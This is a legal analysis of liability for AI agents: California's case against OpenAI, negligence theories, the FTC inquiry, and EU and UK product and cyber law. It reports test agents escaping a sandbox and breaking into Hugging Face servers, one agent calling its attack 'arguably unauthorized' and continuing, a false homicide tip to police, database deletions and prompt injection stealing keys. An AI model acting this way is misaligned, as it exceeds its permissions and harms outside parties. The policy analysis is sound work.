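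Showing that competitors have the same problem would give OpenAI only a limited legal defence. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about tugboats that lost their cargo in a storm, the owners argued that most tugs carried no working radio to receive weather warnings. Judge Learned Hand held them liable anyway, because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". California juries may likewise consider an industry's usual practice, but it doesn't settle what is reasonable. OpenAI would have a better defence if it could show that nobody yet knew how to contain such agents, but it would then have to explain why it could not have stopped the test in June.

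### The orders sought

The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and abate the nuisance. It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, restitution of money or property that OpenAI improperly obtained, and any profits from the violations. The title of the complaint lists only abatement, an injunction, civil penalties and other equitable relief, although Barmann writes that the state wants monetary damages.

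The size of the penalties depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 losses of control once for each defendant, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. Counting each misleading message to customers could make the total far larger. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson, calculated largely from the number of misleading communications about its pelvic mesh implants.

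An injunction may matter more than the money, but it would have to be specific. In 2018, a federal appeals court threw out an order that required the laboratory company LabMD to have a "reasonable" security programme, because the order didn't specify what would satisfy it. An order that only required OpenAI to test its models safely might have the same weakness. The judge could instead require a sealed network, a log that agents can't edit and a rule for stopping a test after an alarm. OpenAI says it has already made some of these changes, so it may argue that an order is unnecessary.

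Hugging Face would get little from these remedies. Civil penalties go to the government, and restitution returns money that the defendant took, while Hugging Face's main loss was the cost of dealing with the attack. To recover that cost, it would have to bring its own claim, most obviously for negligence. States can plead negligence too. Florida's June lawsuit over ChatGPT included claims of negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

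### What a negligence claim requires

A claimant has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it by acting less carefully than a reasonable company would have, and thereby caused harm of a kind that the law compensates.

In California, people generally owe a duty of reasonable care to anyone they might foreseeably injure. But courts make exceptions, and the one for purely financial losses could defeat Hugging Face's claim. After a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes, the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that local businesses could not recover lost income through a negligence claim, because the leak had not damaged their property. Most of Hugging Face's costs were probably staff time and other purely financial losses, so it would have to persuade a court that running unauthorised code on 41 of its servers, or taking its data, damaged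 its property.

Breach would be easier to prove because of the alarm in June. For causation, Hugging Face would have to show that the attack would not have happened if OpenAI had taken more care, and that the attack was the kind of result that made OpenAI's conduct risky. Stopping ExploitGym in June would have prevented the break-in in July, and a cyberattack is an obvious risk with agents trained and told to find security flaws. OpenAI could reply that the agents also exploited flaws in Hugging Face's software. Under California's rule of comparative fault, carelessness by Hugging Face would reduce its compensation but not eliminate it.

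### Weighing the cost of a sandbox

Learned Hand also gave the best-known account of breach, in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. Under his test, an owner who skips a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so the relevant probability is how much the precaution would reduce the chance of an accident.

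Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer is about to test a model's hacking skills. A stricter sandbox would cost $400,000 in engineering and delay. It would reduce the chance that agents get out and attack someone from 2% to 0.2%, and such an attack would cost outsiders $30 million on average. The sandbox would therefore reduce the expected loss by $540,000 (1.8% of $30 million), which is more than it would cost, so the developer should build it. The next table shows what happens when some of these figures change.

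| Precaution | Cost | Chance of an attack | Loss if it happens | Expected loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter sandbox | $400,000 | Falls from 2% to 0.2% | $30 million | $540,000 |
| Stricter sandbox, smaller loss | $400,000 | Falls from 2% to 0.2% | $10 million | $180,000 |
| Pausing the test after an alarm | $100,000 | Falls from 20% to 2% | $30 million | $5.4 million |

With the smaller loss, the stricter sandbox is no longer worth its cost, and a developer could defend not using one. But pausing after an alarm is worth 54 times its cost, because an attack is much more likely once there has been an alarm. The warnings of May and June are therefore very important to the case against OpenAI. The company might be able to justify its original sandbox, but it would have trouble justifying its decision to carry on after them.

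The calculation is difficult mainly because nobody knows the probabilities. Before 2026 there were hardly any recorded incidents of this kind from which to estimate them. Rare disasters can also dominate the result. If the test carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $50 billion attack on a power grid, that risk alone would add $5 million to the expected loss. A developer that estimated the chance at 1 in a million would add only $50,000, and a court would have no good way to choose between the two estimates.

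The calculation also leaves out the value of the test. If a stricter sandbox made the test less realistic and so less informative, that drawback would belong in B. On the other side of the formula, some harms have no obvious price, such as suspicion falling on an innocent person because of a false tip to the police. The formula also adds up burdens and losses regardless of who bears them. When OpenAI skips a precaution, it saves money while strangers who never agreed to the test bear the risk. California juries don't have to use the formula, since the judge asks them what a reasonably careful person would have done.

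Even a correct calculation deters a developer only if the developer can pay. The four nonprofits quote Anthropic's November filing to investors, in which the company warned that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might be too great for the whole insurance industry to underwrite. A company that would go bankrupt after a $50 billion loss has no financial reason to prevent a $500 billion one. For harms of that size, the law would have to require precautions in advance.

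### Guidance as evidence of reasonable care

California courts presume negligence if a defendant violated a statute or regulation and caused the kind of harm it was meant to prevent, to someone it was meant to protect. The defendant then has to justify its conduct. Violating voluntary guidance doesn't create this presumption. A claimant would normally present the guidance through an expert witness, who would explain that competent developers knew about a precaution and could have taken it. The defendant's expert could answer that few companies followed the guidance, or that it was too vague to apply to the test in question.

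The five-country guidance of 1 May is the most useful document for a claim about the July attack, because OpenAI had ten weeks to read it beforehand. For example, it recommends narrow credentials, but many of OpenAI's test agents shared one. OpenAI could argue that the agencies wrote mainly for organisations putting agents to work, and that a research test is different. That argument has some merit, since the same agencies later published separate advice on tests. But the principle of least privilege is half a century old, and OpenAI's engineers did not need the guidance to know it.

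OpenAI's own policies may be better evidence than guidance from others, because they show which precautions OpenAI thought necessary and practical. A jury can consider a breach of those policies, but a breach doesn't automatically prove negligence. If it did, a company would face less legal risk with lax policies than with strict ones it sometimes broke.

Later documents, such as the US practices of October, can't set the standard for what OpenAI did in July, because a court judges a defendant by what it knew or should have known at the time. They might help show that a precaution was technically possible, if an expert could testify that the same method existed before the attack. They would count fully against a developer whose agents escaped later, for example in December. They are also relevant to Bonta's request for an injunction, because a judge deciding what OpenAI must do in the future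 should use the best advice available now.

In California, a claimant generally can't use a company's later repairs to prove that it was negligent, because companies might otherwise delay fixing a danger for fear of seeming to admit fault. So Hugging Face could not argue that OpenAI must have been careless in July because it rebuilt its sandboxes in August. Hugging Face could use the repairs for other purposes, such as rebutting a claim that better isolation was impossible.

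### AB 316 and the defence of autonomy

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a developer cannot avoid liability by arguing that the agent, not the company, decided to attack. The same rule applies to those who modify or use the agent. Bonta took the same position at his press conference, rejecting the idea "that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

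Under AB 316, a claimant suing a developer still has to prove negligence or some other ground for liability, and the defendant keeps its other defences. It can present evidence that its conduct did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. OpenAI could not argue in court that its agents chose Hugging Face as a target by themselves, but it could argue that no reasonable engineer would have expected them to find unknown flaws in Artifactory, or that the makers of the flawed software share the blame.

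AB 316 lets a developer argue that a harm was unforeseeable but not that the agent acted autonomously, and the two arguments are close. Saying that nobody could have predicted what an agent did may be just another way of saying that it acted on its own. Courts could separate the two by asking what kind of harm was foreseeable. A developer can know that an agent told to exploit flaws might exploit a real one without being able to predict which one. If courts instead required the developer to have foreseen the exact sequence of events, AB 316 would achieve very little.

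Sharing the blame may also cost the victim less than it seems. In California, a victim can usually collect its whole financial loss, minus its own share of fault, from any one of the companies responsible. That company must then recover the other companies' shares from them. If a test environment's supplier went bankrupt, for example, the developer, not the victim, would bear the supplier's share.

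### Rival theories of liability

In an ordinary negligence case, a court examines how carefully the company behaved. Under a "Reasonable Agent" standard, the court would instead compare the agent's behaviour with what a reasonable agent would have done in the same situation, and hold a company responsible if the agent fell short. Employers are already liable for their employees' carelessness in much this way, even if they hired and supervised them well. The legal scholar Ryan Abbott made a related proposal in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), when self-driving cars were the usual example.

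This standard would help victims, because they could rely on the agent's transcript instead of reconstructing who at the company ignored which alarm. The OpenAI agent that called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and carried on would clearly fall short of a reasonable human tester. But courts would have to decide what to compare the agent with. Other AI models have also broken into real systems, so comparing it with them might set a very low standard. Comparing it with a careful professional would make developers liable for many mistakes that they don't yet know how to prevent. The standard also doesn't directly resolve cases where an agent behaves reasonably on false information, such as a prompt that wrongly states it has no internet access.

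Under product liability, the claimant argues that the product's design was defective. In California, once the claimant shows that the design caused an injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This is roughly Hand's comparison, except that the company, which has the information, has to make it. Both customers and bystanders can sue. An agent seems a good candidate for a design defect claim if the vendor shipped it with full disk access and no approval prompts when it could have limited access and required approval by default.

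A product liability claim faces two obstacles. First, courts have traditionally applied product liability to physical goods and have only begun to extend it to software. In 2025, for example, a federal judge in Florida let such claims proceed over the design of a chatbot app from Character.AI. Second, strict product liability applies to products a company puts on the market, and mainly covers physical injury and property damage. OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the July attack, so this theory suits a claim over a customer's deleted files much better than one over an incident during testing. The European Union has dealt with some of these problems by statute.

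A third theory places responsibility on whoever loosened the controls. It is attractive because it holds responsible the party that controlled the agent's access. An employer that disables the sandbox and gives an agent an administrator's password, for example, would be responsible. In the Hugging Face case, this theory would also hold OpenAI responsible, because OpenAI trained the model, built the sandbox and switched off the filters itself.

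The theory is less convincing when a vendor makes the controls easy to remove and knows that people remove them. Anthropic knows from its own data how common bypass mode is, so it could hardly call the practice unforeseeable. Users accept responsibility in a dialog, which may protect Anthropic from their claims but can't bind a stranger whose server the agent damages. A court could find both the user and the vendor at fault and divide the loss according to how much each contributed. A vendor that shipped the agent with narrow access and a clear warning would then deserve a much smaller share than one that shipped it with all access enabled.

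### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

Federal consumer protection law offers another route. In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of that law. The FTC reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

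The FTC can act against unfair practices as well as deceptive ones, even if the company promised nothing. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. In 2015, a federal appeals court confirmed in a case against the hotel company Wyndham that poor data security can meet this test. If an agent breaks into a database of medical records, the patients can't avoid the injury, so unfairness fits harm to strangers better than deception does.

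But the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of this kind, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision made it harder for the agency to recover money for victims. Its cases often end in a settlement that requires a security programme and outside audits, typically for 20 years, with fines if the company breaks the agreement. Such a settlement could bind an AI company to specific limits on what its agents can access, well before Congress passes a law. The two investigations could also reinforce each other, because a company that gave California and the FTC conflicting accounts of its incidents would risk a new claim of deception.

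## European Union product law, and the United Kingdom's voluntary codes

In the United States, people harmed by AI agents must mostly rely on laws written for other purposes, as California does in its case against OpenAI. The European Union has three laws that apply to software directly. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software products, the AI Act regulates AI models and systems, and the revised Product Liability Directive determines when a manufacturer must pay for the damage its product causes. The United Kingdom relies on voluntary codes and older law.

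Suppose a Danish company starts selling Tiller, an invented coding agent, in February 2027. Customers download it to their own computers, where it edits files, runs commands and connects to their databases. The company built the harness, but the model belongs to an American developer and runs on that developer's servers. By default, Tiller has all the rights of the user's account and runs without a sandbox or approval prompts, much like OpenClaw.

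| Law | What it covers | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Duties of companies that make general-purpose models | 2 August 2025; the European Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting of exploited flaws and severe incidents | 11 September 2026 |
| Product Liability Directive | Damage caused by defective products | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
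| AI Act | High-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Secure design, secure defaults and repairs | 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act | High-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2028, postponed from August 2027 |

The EU agreed to the two postponements in June 2026. Tiller's maker can therefore sell it for about ten months before any of these laws requires a secure default, but may have to pay for damage from the first day.

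### What the Cyber Resilience Act covers

*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, applies to commercial software and hardware that can connect to a device or network. Most duties fall on the manufacturer, the person or company that markets the product under its own name. Tiller's manufacturer is the Danish company.

The Commission published guidance on the act in July 2026. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), under this guidance the act covers software that users receive and run themselves, but usually not software that runs remotely. Tiller is covered because customers download it. If the company ran Tiller on its own servers and customers used it through a browser, the act would usually not cover it. Another EU law, the NIS 2 Directive, requires larger cloud companies to manage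 security risks, but it sets no default settings for their products.

The distinction between hosted and installed agents has little to do with danger, since either kind can delete a database just as quickly. It also gives vendors a reason to host their agents, while the American ruling on Perplexity's Comet gives them a reason to run agents on customers' computers.

The act also covers remote processing that a product needs in order to work, but only if the manufacturer developed the processing software or is responsible for it. Tiller's model probably falls outside this definition because another company developed it independently. If the American developer sold its own installed agent, as Anthropic does with Claude Code, its model would probably count as part of the product. Tiller's maker must still account for the model, because it has to assess the risks of the whole product and take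 care that components from other companies don't make it insecure.

### Secure defaults and a small attack surface

The manufacturer must assess its product's cybersecurity risks and then meet all of the act's essential requirements that apply to the product. Several of these requirements concern what an agent can access.

| Requirement | What it could mean for Tiller |
|---|---|
| Secure by default configuration | The sandbox and approval prompts are on when the customer installs it |
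| Protection from unauthorised access | Other programs and strangers can't give it commands or take its credentials |
| Protection of data against changes the user hasn't authorised | A request to fix a bug doesn't allow it to delete a database |
| Limited attack surface | It has no tools or open connections that it doesn't need |
| Reduced impact of incidents | Narrow credentials and delayed deletion limit the damage |
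| Records of relevant activity | It logs its access to data, unless the user opts out |

The right-hand column is an interpretation, because the act doesn't mention sandboxes or approval prompts. Lawmakers kept the requirements general so they would apply to everything from baby monitors to operating systems. Orrick reports that, under the guidance, a manufacturer can't base its assessment on its own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. If available measures can't deal with a risk, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. Tiller's maker could still argue that a coding agent needs broad access and that its customers are programmers who understand the risk, but convenience alone would be a weak reason for leaving the sandbox off.

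A business customer can agree to a less secure default only for a tailor-made product. Tiller is a standard product, so its maker couldn't avoid the requirement with a clause in its terms of service. Customers could still loosen the settings themselves, and the act doesn't specify how easy the manufacturer may make this. A product with a secure default might be allowed to let customers do this with either a well-hidden "yolo" flag or a large button on the first screen.

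A potentially more troublesome requirement is that products reach the market without "known exploitable vulnerabilities". The act defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could use effectively under practical conditions. Without that definition, the requirement could prohibit nearly every agent that reads outside material, because agents are widely known to be vulnerable to prompt injection. An injection that can only make Tiller write a bad file in a sandbox arguably doesn't meet the definition, while one that can send away the customer's passwords does. On this interpretation, a vendor has to limit what a successful injection can do, but doesn't have to solve prompt injection. The Commission has not settled whether this interpretation is correct, and a vendor would be unwise to wait for a court to decide.

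For most products, the manufacturer can carry out the conformity assessment itself. Stricter procedures apply to categories that the act lists as important, including browsers and password managers. The list would cover Comet, which is a browser, but it does not include coding agents, so an authority might not examine Tiller's defaults until something has gone wrong. Fines for breaching the essential requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide yearly sales, whichever is higher.

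A product already on the market on 11 December 2027 has to meet the design requirements only if its maker substantially modifies it afterwards. An update that let Tiller send emails would probably count as a substantial modification, since it would add a new way for data to leave. But Orrick notes that the manufacturer doesn't then have to bring the whole product into compliance. A company that launches early may therefore be able to keep some weak defaults for longer.

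### Repairs and reports

From December 2027, manufacturers must repair vulnerabilities "without delay" and provide security updates, which must be free for standard products. These duties last at least five years, unless customers are likely to use the product for less time. The act sets no number of days for a repair, so a regulator assessing a delay like Microsoft's with EchoLeak would have to decide whether the difficulty of the repair justified it.

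The reporting deadlines already apply. Suppose attackers hide instructions in the documentation of a popular software package, and Tiller follows them and sends out customers' keys. If Tiller's maker has reliable evidence of this at 9 a.m. on a Monday, it must send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and a fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. A final report is due within 14 days after a corrective measure becomes available, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. The reports go to a national computer security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The company must also tell the affected users.

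If Tiller deleted a database by mistake, this rule would not apply, because an "actively exploited" vulnerability requires a malicious actor. But manufacturers must also report severe incidents, which include events that impair a product's ability to protect important data, even if nobody acted maliciously. A deletion that nobody asked for could qualify. The company might reply that Tiller's protections worked as designed and that the agent used a valid permission. Authorities will have to decide whether an agent's own mistake is a security incident, and therefore whether companies must report cases like those at Replit and PocketOS.

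The European Union also addressed a concern raised in the American debate, that companies will look less hard for incidents if they suffer for reporting them. Notifying the authorities does not in itself increase a manufacturer's liability, though the manufacturer can still be liable for the underlying flaw. Anyone may also report near-misses voluntarily.

### Free and open-source agents

The act treats free and open-source software such as OpenClaw more leniently. The manufacturer's duties apply only if someone supplies the software commercially, for example by charging for it or by requiring users' personal data for purposes other than improving it. Donations don't normally make a project commercial. People who contribute code but don't control releases have no duties.

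An organisation that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use may be a "steward". The OpenClaw Foundation could be one, since companies have contributed staff to the project and built products on it. A steward must have a security policy, cooperate with authorities and report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that it is involved in development. It doesn't have to provide a secure default, and authorities can't fine it. If the foundation is a steward, OpenClaw could keep its sandbox off by default without breaching the act.

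If Tiller's maker built its paid product on OpenClaw, it would have all of a manufacturer's duties for Tiller. It would have to check the code it took from OpenClaw, report any vulnerability it found to OpenClaw's maintainers and share its fix with them. This division is sensible because it puts the work on a company that earns money from the software. But it gives little protection to someone who installs the free version at home.

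### The AI Act's duties for models and high-risk uses

The AI Act distinguishes between the provider of a general-purpose model (here, the American developer), the provider of an AI system (the Danish company) and the deployers who use the system (Tiller's business customers).

The developer must document its model and give companies that build on it enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. If the model is among the most capable, the developer must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes four risks that the code requires developers to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must test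 models with tools attached, as part of an agent, and hold back a model whose risks are unacceptable.

These duties could make Tiller's model less likely to misuse its access, but they don't limit that access. The model's developer doesn't know which databases Tiller's customers will connect, and Tiller's maker may not know how the model behaves after fifty failed commands.

The act's strictest duties for systems apply only to high-risk uses, including some in recruitment, education and critical infrastructure. Writing code for an online shop isn't one of them. But Tiller can also read documents and compare people, so a customer could connect it to a recruitment inbox and have it rank applicants, which is a high-risk use.

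Under the Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer isn't enough if the other material shows that these uses are feasible and foreseeable. Tiller's maker couldn't advertise the agent for "any office job" and rely on a footnote that excludes recruitment. If it excluded recruitment properly and a customer used Tiller for recruitment anyway, the customer could become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the provider's duties. A 2026 amendment obliges the original provider to help in such cases with documentation, known failures and technical access, unless it "clearly specified" that customers should not adapt the system for high-risk uses.

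A high-risk version of Tiller would have to let people understand its limits, override its decisions and stop it. Its design would also have to take account of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This would be hard to do, since the testers in Anthropic's study rarely refused dangerous commands. An "approve" button that the recruiter clicked 200 times a day would do little to meet this requirement. Tiller would also have to resist outsiders' attempts to change its behaviour, such as an instruction hidden in a CV. If it met the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements and its maker showed that this gave the necessary protection, it would be presumed to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

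### Why the AI Act fits agents poorly

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that each party has a distinct role. Tiller fits these assumptions poorly because a customer can add tools on the second day, and the resulting risk depends on the model, the harness and the customer's own systems together.

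Under the act, whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is for. This test leaves out much of the danger of excessive access, because the damage an agent can do depends largely on what it can reach. A recruitment agent that can read only a folder of CVs is high-risk, which is reasonable because it can treat applicants unfairly. But a coding agent that can delete a hospital's appointment records may not be high-risk if its maker sells it only for programming.

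Gardhouse and colleagues also criticise how the act measures performance. The act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and consistent. Accuracy is easy to define for software that recognises images, but an agent that allocates scarce housing has to weigh efficiency, fairness and local priorities, and there may be no single correct answer. Testing before sale can also mislead. In one of their examples, Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. The staff there found new ways to manipulate it, which a test in the first office would not have revealed.

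The AI Act adds few limits on what an ordinary coding agent can access, and the Cyber Resilience Act is more useful for such agents. The AI Act's definition of an AI system includes systems with "varying levels of autonomy", so it doesn't exclude agents. The code of practice covers agents explicitly, and the 2026 amendment improves the flow of information to companies further down the supply chain. But these provisions help mainly with the most capable models and with high-risk uses.

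### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. After agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests, the Office asked both companies how they test and contain their models. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported on the inquiry on 17 October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was still assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month. The companies could face fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, but the money would not go to the organisations whose systems were broken into.

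Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover these tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model or system reaches the market, so that researchers can experiment without the paperwork required for a product. Whether the exemption applies will depend on each model's status when OpenAI tested it. It fits the company's research model well, because OpenAI never intended to release that model, but it doesn't fit a model that was already on sale.

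The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the act defines as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. OpenAI's agents attacked real companies, but OpenAI meant them to stay in a sandbox, so their escape fits this definition poorly. Anthropic's test on live websites, which led to the false homicide tip, comes closer.

The Commission has a better argument that avoids the exemption. Both companies sell highly capable models in the EU and have signed the code of practice, which requires them to assess the risk of loss of control. The Commission could ask whether the companies gave enough weight to their test results when they assessed the models on sale. This investigation would concern the released products, but it could examine the sandboxes as evidence.

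If the exemption covers the tests, a developer has legal duties for the model it sells but not for a more dangerous one that it keeps in-house under weak containment. The exemption makes sense for an experiment that stays in the laboratory, but not for one that reaches other people's servers. Lawmakers could keep the exemption for research and still require containment.

The Commission's power to fine model providers began on 2 August 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face and the intrusions by Anthropic's models. The providers' duties had applied since August 2025, but the companies are likely to argue that the Commission can't punish conduct from before it had the power to fine. The Commission would have a stronger case over any failures that continued after that power began.

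### A claim for a deleted database

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) gives some owners of deleted databases a simple way to recover the loss, which neither of the two acts does. It makes a manufacturer liable for damage caused by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was as careful as it could be. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

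Suppose Marta, a retired teacher in Belgium, buys Tiller in March 2027 to build a private website for her family's letters. Her database holds 4,000 scans. She asks Tiller to fix the search page. Tiller classifies the database as corrupt and deletes it, along with the backup on the same disk.

The directive treats software as a product whether the customer installs it or uses it online, so it would also cover a hosted Tiller. It also counts the destruction or corruption of data as damage. Marta can claim because she is a private individual who used the data only for private purposes.

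Marta can sue the Danish company as Tiller's manufacturer. The model counts as a component because it is a service that Tiller can't work without, so its American developer may also be liable if the model itself was defective. But a component's maker is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product, and the developer could argue that the Danish company chose to give the model unlimited access. If both companies are liable, Marta can collect the whole sum from either, and they can settle their shares between themselves.

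A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Marta would argue that nobody expects a request about a search page to erase an archive. The company couldn't defeat the claim just by showing that it had warned her, because a warning doesn't make an otherwise defective product safe. It couldn't blame the agent's autonomy either. Under the directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

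**Proof.** Marta must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but she doesn't have Tiller's design documents. Once she shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence in a form she can understand. The court presumes that Tiller was defective if the company doesn't comply, or if Tiller obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the case is too technically complex for her to prove, she may need to show only that a defect was likely. The company can try to rebut each presumption.

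The directive also presumes that a product is defective if it breaches mandatory safety requirements, such as those in the Cyber Resilience Act, that were meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Marta bought Tiller before the requirement of a secure default took effect, so she can't use this presumption to show that the missing sandbox was a defect. Someone who buys a new version in 2028 could.

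**Compensation.** A recovery firm charges Marta €900 and recovers half the scans. Rescanning the other 2,000 letters costs €1 each, so her loss is €2,900. Even if the company's terms limit its liability to three months' fees, that limit does not affect her claim. Small changes to the facts would change the result.

| What is different | Likely compensation for the data |
|---|---|
| Nothing | €2,900 |
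| An attacker's prompt injection exploited a defect in Tiller and caused the deletion | €2,900, because an outsider's act doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability |
| Marta had ignored an update that added approval prompts, and the court puts 20% of the blame on her | €2,320 |
| She could restore everything from a free backup | Nothing |
| She also used the archive for paid research | Nothing |
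| The database belonged to a company | Nothing |

The last two rows exclude most of the losses that coding agents are likely to cause. Neither PocketOS nor the car rental businesses that depended on it could have claimed under the directive. The European Union excluded data with any professional use to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits. This keeps the system affordable for manufacturers, but strict liability then covers a hobbyist's letters and not a company's customer records. Companies can often negotiate contracts or buy insurance, which is a fair reason to protect them less, though the reason is weaker for small firms.

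The directive doesn't cover data leaks as such, because leaked data still exists. People whose personal data leaked in an attack like EchoLeak would have to rely on data protection law. Financial losses alone don't qualify either. Free software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, so Marta would have no claim under the directive against OpenClaw's volunteers. If a company had built OpenClaw into a paid product, she could sue that company.

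The manufacturer can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced knowledge available. This would be difficult for Tiller's maker after the well-publicised deletions of 2025 and 2026. A more practical obstacle would arise if Belgium missed the deadline for passing its national law, since a directive generally binds private companies only through national law. Marta might then have to wait or rely on older rules.

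### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the Commission proposed a second directive for people who sue over AI under national fault rules. It would have allowed courts to order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, it would have required courts to presume that a company's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

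The withdrawal matters most to businesses, which the Product Liability Directive leaves out but which could have used the proposed rules. A company whose database Tiller deleted must prove fault and causation under the applicable national law, with whatever access to evidence that law provides. Critics had argued that the proposal would add another layer of rules before anyone knew how the AI Act and the new product liability rules worked. That was a reasonable argument for waiting, but the wait hurts small companies. The proposal would have solved only part of their problem, since its disclosure rules applied to high-risk systems and Tiller usually isn't one.

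### The same agent in the United Kingdom

If the Danish company also sells Tiller in Britain, two voluntary government codes apply to it. The *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, from January 2025, has 13 principles for developers and operators of AI systems. It recommends giving an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and assessing the risk of those permissions. This recommendation is closer to least privilege than the Cyber Resilience Act's general wording. The *Software Security Code of Practice*, from May 2025, has 14 principles for software vendors, including secure defaults, timely updates and a process for receiving vulnerability reports. The UK cyber agency's later advice on agents is also voluntary.

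| Question | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Must Tiller have a secure default? | Yes, from 11 December 2027, with an exception for some older versions | No, but the software code recommends it |
| Must its maker repair flaws? | Yes, usually for at least five years | No general duty; the code recommends timely updates and a year's notice before support ends |
| Must its maker report an exploited flaw? | Yes, within 24 hours | No general duty for software, though data protection law covers many leaks of personal data |
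| Can Marta recover her loss? | Yes, without proving carelessness | Probably only if the seller failed to use reasonable care and skill |
| Can a company recover its loss? | Not under the directive | Possibly, in contract or negligence |

Britain has binding security rules for consumer products that connect to the internet, such as cameras and smart speakers, but they don't cover software sold by itself. Its strict product liability law dates from 1987 and applies to "goods", which probably don't include downloaded software. A deleted file is also hard to fit into the law's definition of property damage. The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, has been reviewing that law since 2025.

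Marta would do better under the Consumer Rights Act 2015. A trader who supplies digital content that damages a consumer's device or other digital content must repair the damage or pay compensation if reasonable care and skill would have prevented it. Marta would therefore have to show what a careful seller would have done. The two codes would help her, because an expert could point out that the government had recommended narrow permissions and secure defaults two years before she bought Tiller. But she could bring this claim only against the trader who sold her the software, not against the American developer.

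If Tiller deleted a British company's database, the company would first seek compensation under its contract. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a court can refuse to enforce an unreasonable limit on liability in a supplier's standard terms, although the act exempts some international contracts. A negligence claim would be harder, because English courts rarely award compensation for purely financial loss and may not treat lost data as damaged property.

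The British approach has some advantages. The government can revise a code in months, and it could recommend specific limits for AI systems while EU lawmakers were still relying on general wording that also had to cover products such as baby monitors. Small vendors also avoid the cost of formal assessments. But a vendor can ignore the codes and still sell its product unless customers insist on compliance. Unlike a government department or a bank, Marta can't write the codes into her contracts.

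British customers may still benefit from the EU's rules. A vendor that sells Tiller in both markets has to build a secure default for its EU customers by December 2027, and maintaining a less secure version for Britain would cost extra. But that version would only require changing a few settings, and the vendor may decide it is worth the cost if broad access makes Tiller more popular.
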